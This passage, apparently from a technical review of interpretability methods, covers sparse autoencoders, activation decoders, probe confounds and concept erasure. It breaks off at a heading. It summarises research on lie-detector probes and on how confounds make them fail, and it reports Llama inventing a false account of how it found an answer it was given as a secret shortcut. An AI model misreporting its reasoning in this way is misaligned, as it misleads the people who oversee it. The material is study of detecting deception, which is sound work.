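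For this reason, many studies also report how much the language model's own loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. They usually divide that rise by the rise from deleting the activations, and the result depends on whether deleting means replacing them with zeros or with their average. Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 nats with the reconstruction, 10 with zeros and 4 with the average. The autoencoder then preserves 98% of the performance when compared with zeros and 95% when compared with the average.

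### Controls for sparse autoencoders

A random-weight control is as useful here as it is for probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They compared the two sets of autoencoders on reconstruction quality and an automated interpretability score. To produce the score, a language model describes each latent from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to judge which marked words in other examples activate it.

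In many settings, both measures were similar for trained and random networks. In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the two overlapped. The scores dropped to about chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise at every occurrence. Trained and random networks probably score similarly because random layers preserve much of the sparse structure already present in language, such as the rarity of any particular word.

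The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens that activated each latent, which Heap and colleagues measured by the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models it tended to stay low, because most latents responded to only one token or a few. An autoencoder can therefore reach the same low loss when its latents detect little more than individual tokens.

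Random controls do reveal a difference when researchers know what the autoencoder's latents should represent. Shi and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which predicting the board from the latents scored 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Linear probes on the trained model's activations scored 0.98, so the autoencoder had lost some information that a linear probe could read from the activations.

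Korznikov and others used a different control. They left the language model intact but froze part of each autoencoder at its random starting values, or let it change only slightly. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe could use only one latent. The small differences show that these scores depend little on the learned directions, though not that learning is useless, since the rest of each autoencoder was still trained.

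If latents corresponded to concepts, they should make good inputs for probes, especially when data are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and others tested this with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, probes on latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the original activations in all four situations, although they did better on some datasets. Adding latent probes to a set of standard probes did not reliably help. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a concept is easier to detect in the latents than in the activations. It also does not show whether any particular latent matches a concept, which the comparison did not test.

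### Losses with several terms

Instead of fixing the number of active latents, many sparse autoencoders add a penalty on their size:

total loss = reconstruction error + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

This is a composite loss, and the coefficient λ is the researcher's choice. Suppose model A has a reconstruction error of 0.10 and a sparsity term of 20, while model B has 0.25 and 4. Here is how they compare:

| Coefficient λ | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
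|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 | B |
| 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 | A |

The models are the same in both rows. Their order reverses where the totals are equal, at λ = (0.25 − 0.10) / (20 − 4) ≈ 0.0094. A paper that reported only the totals at λ = 0.01 would make B look slightly better, although B's reconstruction error is 2.5 times A's.

Changing the scale of the activations can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If a researcher multiplies all activations by 10, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 but the latents grow only by a factor of 10. With λ still at 0.01, A's total becomes 10 + 2 = 12 and B's becomes 25 + 0.4 = 25.4, so A now has the lower total. Keeping the original balance would require a λ of 0.1. The same λ can therefore give the penalty a different weight relative to the error in two layers whose activations differ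 in size.

The penalty also creates a residual. If the correct value of a latent is a and its direction has length 1, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the learned value, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9, which leaves a residual of 0.1 even though its direction is correct.

A study should therefore report each term separately, along with the coefficient and the null loss for the reconstruction. One model is better than another regardless of the coefficients only if it is better on every term. Otherwise, a plot of reconstruction error against sparsity for several values of λ shows the trade-off, which can't be seen from the total loss alone.

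### Decoders that answer in words

Some decoders are language models that read activations and answer questions about them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines such a decoder with a sparse code. An encoder turns each of the subject model's activation vectors into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder, a copy of the subject model with some additional trainable weights, receives only these concepts and a question. Because the encoder is not given the question, it has to pass on generally useful information.

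Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers divide a passage of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the first two parts, and the decoder receives the concepts active during the second. It must then predict the third part, with the loss

−Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens of the third part, active concepts)

The decoder could predict many of these tokens without any concepts, because it is a language model and sees the earlier tokens. The right null loss is therefore the loss of a decoder trained in the same way but without the concepts. Huang and colleagues observe that the loss falls steadily during training and infer that the encoder passes on more and more useful information. That is plausible, but the decoder was being trained too, so some of the fall may come from the decoder getting better at predicting web text.

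A lower loss also did not always mean better concepts. In one run without an auxiliary term to revive inactive concepts, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing. Between 36 and 72 million training tokens, the prediction loss kept falling, but the best single concept for each user attribute tested, such as marital status, became a worse detector of that attribute. The auxiliary term can also be negative, which is another reason not to judge such a system by its total loss.

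After this training, the researchers taught the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. In one test, they asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it found the number, Llama usually made up a clever method. The decoder revealed the shortcut more often than Llama did, especially when it received the full activations instead of 16 concepts. This is useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that the decoder detected Llama *using* the shortcut, because the decoder might only have reported that the shortcut was in the prompt. Testing the decoder on a prompt with a shortcut that Llama ignores would distinguish these two explanations.

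In another test, the researchers avoided this problem by adding a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's activations while it processed only the word "Hi." The text could not have revealed the concept, yet the decoder named the right one much more often than Llama itself did.

The sparse code can also be used to check surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half of the time, and a concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on many harmless prompts as well. There is better evidence for the decoder's answers about Llama's mistaken belief that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had also corrected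 the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

### Answers from the prompt or from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder that answers in words can be right without learning anything about the subject model beyond its prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared LIT, which trains a language model to answer questions from another model's activations, with an untrained copy of the same language model that saw only the original text. On Llama 3, both were right 64% of the time on average. On Ministral, LIT was right 61% of the time and the text-only baseline 68%. LIT was therefore no more accurate than the baseline on either model, even though it had the activations.

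They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. The average accuracy over the six kinds of question was again 64%. The activations therefore contain enough information about the prompt that a decoder might get its answers by reconstructing it and using general knowledge.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues made the knowledge of such a decoder differ from the subject model's, and found that the decoder's answers often reflected its own knowledge instead. A test of whether a decoder reads a model's knowledge therefore needs questions whose answers differ between the two models and do not follow from the prompt.

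### When a decoder fails to mention a concept

A wrong or missing answer from a decoder is no more conclusive than a high probe loss. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it had to hint at but never say. They then trained one oracle on the original model's activations and others on those of the fine-tuned copies.

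Training an oracle on the "leaf" model made it worse at finding that word. For copies trained only to give helpful hints in the game, the original oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

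The information seems to have reached these oracles. When the subject model was giving hints, linear probes on a late layer of the oracles identified which of the five words it was hiding about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Yet when the researchers read the same layer with the oracle's own output weights, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among possible next tokens in the "leaf" oracle, compared with 3 in the original one. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 of the oracle raised the probability of the secret word the most, which suggests that the oracle's training interfered with turning the information into an answer.

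The probe results need caution. Bersia and Gaintseva ran similar probes on the subject models and got over 98% accuracy, even when those models were answering unrelated questions such as sums. They warn that examples from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy instead of the word. The same concern applies to the probes inside the oracles, because their data came from only ten copies and also weren't split by copy.

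The original oracle could name the secret word, so there is good evidence even without the probes that the subject models' activations contain it. It is less certain that the word is still present inside an oracle that fails to name it. The probability restored by undoing part of the fine-tuning supports this, but the probe accuracy would be much stronger evidence if the test data came from copies not used to train the probe.

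## Ruling out correlated concepts and testing on new data

The probes inside the activation oracles may have detected the fine-tuned copy instead of the secret word. The same can happen with any confound that accompanies the concept in both the training and the test data, because training favours whatever best predicts the labels, even if that isn't the intended concept.

Most of the controls described so far miss confounds. More data of the same kind does not help, because the confound accompanies the concept in the new examples too. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the confound and the concept, so a probe that relies entirely on the confound also falls to chance. A random-weight control shows only that training made the labels easier to read, and trained networks compute confounds too, such as whether a text sounds formal. A probe on the raw input can expose a confound,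 but only one that is easy to read from the input.

### When a confound agrees with the concept 95% of the time

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to detect whether statements are true. Half of the statements are true, and 95% of all the statements are either true and formal or false and informal. Only two neurons are relevant. The style neuron is +1 for formal statements and −1 for informal ones. The truth neuron averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

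At best, a probe on the style neuron alone gives each formal statement a 95% probability of being true and each informal one 5%. Its accuracy is 95% and its loss is 0.199 nats, so it explains 71% of the null loss of 0.693 without using truth. If the researcher tests it on statements whose style is unrelated to their truth, its accuracy falls to 50% and its loss rises to 1.52, more than twice the null loss.

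Giving the probe both neurons does not solve the problem. With unlimited training data, the best probe computes 2.94 × style + 2 × truth, where 2.94 is the log-odds of 95%. Here is how accurate the probes are:

| Probe | Style and truth agree | Style and truth disagree | Ordinary test data (95% agree) | Separated test data (50% agree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style neuron only | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
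| Both neurons, ordinary training data | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| Both neurons, separated training data | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second probe has the highest accuracy on ordinary test data but gets two thirds of the conflicting examples wrong. An ordinary test set of 1,000 statements contains only about 50 of these examples, so they hardly affect the average. The third probe detects truth best because it learned to ignore style, but it has the lowest accuracy of the three on ordinary test data.

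*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment like the one in the first row. The representation lacked the concept but contained a feature for the network's main task. The probe was about 50% accurate when the concept and the main task were uncorrelated. Its accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

The amount of correlation a probe can tolerate depends on the data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated over 380,000 sentences and controlled how often pairs of properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, occurred together. The probes' scores followed the true labels equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then less well. Two balanced yes-or-no properties with a correlation of 0.5 agree in 75% of examples, and the 95% agreement above corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. Mueller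 and colleagues add that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a few counterexamples are enough.

### Breaking the correlation

**Matched pairs** differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For example, "The man with the children" and "The men with the children" differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, but their last noun is the same. A probe that relies on the last noun to classify the subject will therefore be right on only one of them.

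Creating the pairs can introduce a confound. Mishra and colleagues found that the model that rewrote their exam answers made the correct ones longer. For a later test with questions patients had posted online, they had a language model extract a correct claim from a doctor's reply and make a wrong version by negating it or swapping one medical term. The two versions could differ by at most two words. A classifier using only word count then had an AUROC of 0.51, so length no longer distinguished correct claims from wrong ones, although the word "not" might have.

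**Splits by source** put all examples from one template, author, document or fact on the same side of the split. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style statements and tested them on the same material in three other styles. The average AUROC fell by 0.053 when the test included facts from the training set and by 0.095 when it included only new facts, so the overlap had understated the drop by almost half.

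Splitting the data by source reveals clues that vary between sources, but not clues that all the sources share. For instance, if one language model wrote every example, its writing patterns will appear on both sides of any split. The researcher then needs test data that the model didn't write.

**Conflict tests** reverse the usual correlation by using examples that contain either the concept or the confound, but not both. A probe that follows the concept has an AUROC near 1 on these examples, and one that follows the confound has an AUROC near 0. A score well below 0.5 is therefore much stronger evidence that the probe follows the confound than a score near 0.5, which may mean only that the probe does not work on the new data.

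In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC was close to 0 on negated versions of the statements, so they ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if they detected whether two names belong together, because "Paris" and "France" also belong together in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but a researcher could not have identified them from the ordinary test score, which was almost perfect for layers 4 to 10 too.

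### Conditional probing

Sometimes the researcher can measure a confound but can't remove it from the data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring what the activations h add to a known variable B:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Y is the label and V is the class of probes, as in the definition of usable information. The researcher trains one probe on B alone and another on B and h joined into a single vector, then subtracts the second test loss from the first. Removing one of two correlated groups of features from the encoding probe in the previous section applies the same logic in reverse.

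The more common method is to train separate probes on B and on h and compare their losses, but this can hide information that h adds to B. Suppose that B is the style of the statements in the invented example and that the activations h contain only the noisy truth neuron. A probe on style has a loss of 0.199 nats and a probe on the activations has a loss of 0.356, so the activations seem less informative than style. But a probe on both has a loss of 0.118, so adding the activations to style reduces the loss by 0.081 nats, or 41%.

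The control tasks left open whether ELMo's first layer predicts parts of speech better than its second only because it makes the word itself easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test this. With the simple comparison, the first layer added 0.20 bits to the word embeddings and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap but does not remove it. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the information not already in the word embeddings lasted much longer. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning made no difference.

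Conditional probing accounts only for confounds that the researcher has thought of and measured accurately. If some style labels are wrong, the activations may reveal the true style, which would inflate the estimate of what they add beyond style. The estimate also depends heavily on the few examples where concept and confound disagree. In the invented example, these are 5% of the data but produce 86% of the 0.081 nats.

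### Stress tests for lie detectors

Lie detection is a hard case because developers train chatbots to be honest, so a true answer is typically also the more likely answer and the one that complies with the chatbot's instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can separate honesty from likelihood and compliance. They compared a new probe of their own with eight probes from earlier work and a version of one of those eight adapted to chat.

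The dataset contains 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant.

In the first test, six of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, which was a role-play prompt for every lie and the assistant prompt for every true answer, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both the lies and the true answers placed after the role-play prompt.

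They also built three conflict tests:

- **Likelihood:** the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, until it expects the next answer to be wrong too.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is in round brackets, "(13)", and the false one follows the instruction, "[11]".

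These are the AUROCs on Llama for the new probe and five of the earlier ones:

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared role-play prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
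| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts, with an AUROC of 0.196. Scores as low as 0.032 are strong evidence that a probe was tracking compliance, or something close to it, instead of truth.

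The low scores with the shared role-play prompt might have occurred because the true answers were not the model's own replies to that prompt. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, so that the lies were now the replies taken from a different prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the role-play prompt, so inserting an answer after a different prompt cannot explain the failure by itself.

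The new probe uses the same kinds of statements as the first probe in the table, plus yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Each question appears with both "yes" and "no" as answers, labelled by whether they are correct. The correct answer therefore disobeys the instruction, and the model assigns it a very low probability. Adding these examples, without any new topics, raised the AUROC with the shared role-play prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, which is good evidence that the confounds caused much of the original probe's error.

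The perfect scores on the conflict tests are less impressive because the training data had already broken two of the three correlations. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that other confounds remain. Their results on Gemma 4 31B support that expectation, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 with the shared role-play prompt. The new probe had weaknesses too. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC with the shared prompt averaged 0.900 over all the roles but was 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

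### Concept vectors that detect the background

Researchers who study image networks often use a linear probe's weights as a concept activation vector, the direction that is supposed to represent a concept such as "horse". *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether these vectors match their concepts for 148 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet50.

They first trained an ordinary probe for each object on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Then they collected images without the object that this probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to separate them from other images without the object. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any images of horses, yet such probes were 74% accurate on average at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for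 the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% figure may overstate the problem, because an image wrongly accepted as a horse might show a donkey, which has real features in common with horses and is usually found in similar surroundings.

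A more direct test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this drop may be because the edited images look unnatural. Probes trained to locate the object within the image scored 63.3% on the ordinary images and 59.0% on the edited ones. Their scores fell much less, but they were still not good detectors.

More training data improved the ordinary probes, probably because larger datasets contain more exceptions, such as horses on beaches instead of grass. It did not improve vectors made from the difference between class averages. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse images, one exception barely changes the average.

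### Changing one thing at a time

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the reason is often unclear because style, topic and difficulty have changed at once. Mishra and colleagues varied these separately for their probes of medical exam answers. The average AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the writing style changed and by 0.03 on medical specialties left out of training. On two other collections of exam questions, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21.

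They also trained probes on shuffled labels. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.488, which was taken as confirmation that the original probes respond to correctness and not to spurious structure. The test cannot show that, because a probe that measured only answer length, a real clue in this dataset, would also have fallen to chance.

The larger drop was on a collection called MedMCQA, where the average AUROC fell to 0.56. To test whether the short, exam-style format was responsible, the researchers had a language model rewrite 100 of the questions as longer patient stories like those in the training data, leaving the answers unchanged. AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the format was not the main cause. The researchers suspect the drop came from how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it.

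### A confound or a narrower concept

A probe that fails on new data may still have found something real, such as truth about medicine rather than truth in general. Ying and colleagues argue that this can happen with truthfulness. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, logic and ethics. But on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the failure to transfer did not rule out a general direction.

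They also removed the directions that worked for every kind of statement and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe predicted truth for one kind of statement and was close to chance on the others, as expected if the network had narrower concepts of truth. But a confound specific to one dataset would give the same result, and a language model wrote many of the statements, which could have introduced one. The result from the probe trained on every kind of statement is ambiguous too, because a linear probe can add several narrow detectors together. Training that probe without one kind of statement and then testing it on that kind would help show whether it had found something general.

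To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to vary the subject area and the suspected confound independently:

| Test data | If the probe reads a narrower concept | If the probe reads the confound |
|---|---|---|
| Same area, confound reversed | AUROC stays high | AUROC falls below 0.5 |
| New area, confound as in training | AUROC is near 0.5 | AUROC stays high |
| New area, confound absent | AUROC is near 0.5 | AUROC is near 0.5 |

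The last row is the usual transfer test, which cannot distinguish the two. The compliance test for lie detectors is closer to the first row, and its very low scores suggest a confound.

Mishra and colleagues' results nearly fill in the second row. When the language model that had written their training data also rewrote the answers to the same 100 MedMCQA questions, the original probe's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73. The medical content was meant to stay the same, so the probe had probably learned some of that model's writing habits, perhaps including its habit of making correct answers longer. The probe had learned more than those habits, because on the patients' questions, where the right and wrong claims were equally long, the AUROC was still 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B, although it was only 0.54 for the smallest model. The best explanation is that the probe uses some information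 about correctness along with whatever else predicted the labels.

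## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A probe can pass every test for confounds even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activations and observing the output.

### Networks encode properties they do not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. They proceeded as follows:

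1. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since tense never varies, it cannot help a network choose an answer.
2. They trained one network on these pairs and another on equally many ordinary pairs.
3. They froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present on separate sentences that included both tenses.

They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the probe accuracies for one of their four designs, where guessing gives 50%:

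| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With random starting embeddings, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for a network trained on the full collection. Even then, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1% compared with 63.8%).

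In an artificial version of the task, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and probes detected it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with shorter activation vectors encoded the "c" less well, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

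These results show that we cannot tell from probe accuracy whether a task needs a property. The ordinary network may still use tense, since the researchers did not test this by intervening on its activations.

### Amnesic probing

One kind of intervention removes the concept and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's last layer, where the model's task is to predict words. They erased each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

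1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the component of every activation vector along the classifier's weights: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. A classifier for several classes has several weight vectors, and this step removes them all.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none beats always guessing the most common class by more than one percentage point.
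4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Any large change to the activations can hurt a network, so they also removed equally many random directions. Word prediction was 94% accurate before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
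| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 94% (93.86%) |

Probes could find phrase boundaries easily, yet erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. But erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure, although six is too few to establish a general rule.

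The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it appears from the fall from 94% to 7%. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed these boundaries in earlier layers.

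### Why removal can damage the wrong thing

Amnesic probing assumes that the classifier's weights point to the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that the weights may point partly to something else, even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution on separable data.

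Suppose the activations have one entry for the concept and one for the network's main task. In hard examples, the concept entry is +1 or −1, and the task entry always matches it. In easy examples, the concept entry is +3 or −3, and the task entry is +1 or −1 regardless of the concept entry's sign. A classifier that uses only the concept entry is always right, with a margin of 1. Giving both entries equal weight is also always right but raises the margin to 1.41, so training moves the classifier toward equal weights.

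INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). This turns a hard example (1, 1) into (0, 0), which contains neither the concept nor the task, and an easy example (3, 1) into (1, −1), which flips the sign of the task entry. A main-task classifier that uses only the task entry now gets the easy example wrong, even though it never used the concept.

The paper tested this on classifiers trained to ignore a concept, using data where the concept never varied, so erasing it should not have affected them. On a task of detecting contradictions between sentences, erasure reduced accuracy to chance whenever the concept and task were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the concept. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem, because on artificial text the first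 steps made the classifier more sensitive to the concept.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that erases a concept in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat the null loss, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score on that class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the probe's average score is therefore the same for every class, and under a convex loss, variation around that score cannot lower the expected loss.

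For a yes-or-no concept, let c be the covariance of each activation with the label, μ the mean activation vector and Σ the covariance matrix. LEACE then computes

h′ = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Up to scale, the first bracket is the output of a least-squares probe and c is Haufe's activation pattern. LEACE therefore measures the concept along the probe's weights but subtracts it along the pattern.

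This matters for the two neurons from the discussion of weights, which had activations x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d and whose best probe was x₁ − x₂. LEACE subtracts s from the first neuron and leaves (d, d), so the disturbance d is intact. Projecting out the probe's weights instead leaves (s/2 + d, s/2 + d), which puts some of the signal into the second neuron, where there was none before. Projecting out a second probe's weights would then remove everything, including the disturbance.

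On BERT, LEACE erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasing the tags with LEACE barely changed word prediction until layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11, although linear probes find parts of speech most easily in earlier layers.

The paper also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer in turn, so that later layers could not read it from an earlier one. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded parts of speech or on something erased with them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another method with the same guarantee raised the loss to 3.24. On Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than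 the 2.66 from predicting words by their frequency alone, so some of the increase probably comes from disrupting more than part of speech.

### How to read the losses after erasure

After LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the data used for the erasure will match the null loss by construction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result is no evidence about new data, nonlinear probes, or subgroups of the same data.

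Their example is a chest X-ray network whose task is to detect a collapsed lung, while the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose the activations have two entries: z, which is 1 if there is a tube, and w, which is 1 if the lung has collapsed. Each is 1 in half of the patients, and they agree in 90%. LEACE sets the first entry to a constant and turns the second into w − 0.8z + 0.4:

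| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Collapsed lung | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The entry averages 0.5 with or without a tube, so no linear probe can beat the null loss. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the entry is always 0.8 lower for those with a tube, so a flexible probe could use the four values to identify every patient with a tube. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might do the same.

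Erasure has also weakened the signal for the diagnosis. In the 90% of patients where tube and diagnosis agree, the entry used to be 0 or 1 and is now 0.4 or 0.6, so a little noise would cause mistakes even in a classifier that never used the tube. He and colleagues propose instead erasing the concept's average differences within each diagnosis, which here would leave w unchanged. On real X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers of the diagnosis had lost after LEACE.

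A reader therefore needs both the loss of several kinds of concept probe on new data and the network's task loss after concept removal, compared with its task loss after control removals.

| Concept probes after erasure | Task loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| At least one beats the null loss | Unchanged | Little, because the network may use what remains |
| At least one beats the null loss | Rises more than in the controls | Later layers used something that the erasure removed, but its full effect is unknown |
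| None beats the null loss | Unchanged | Later layers do not need the concept from this layer, though they may get it elsewhere |
| None beats the null loss | Rises more than in the controls | Later layers used the concept or something erased with it |

### Interchange interventions

Erasure tests whether the output gets worse. An interchange intervention tests whether it changes in the specific way the concept predicts. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base's component along a direction u (of length 1) with the source's:

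h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

The network continues from h_new, and the researcher compares its output with the output that the hypothesis predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network has two neurons and answers "true" if their activations add up to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that it represents p and q separately and then combines them.

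The base input has p false and q true, with neuron values (−0.34, 0.94). The source input has both true, with neuron values (0.60, 1.28). Moving p from the source to the base should make the answer "true". Copying only the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", contrary to the prediction. But the network stores p along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Replacing the base's component along this direction, which is 0, with the source's, which is 1, gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88, and the answer becomes "true", as predicted.

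The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, whose output matches the prediction.

### Distributed alignment search

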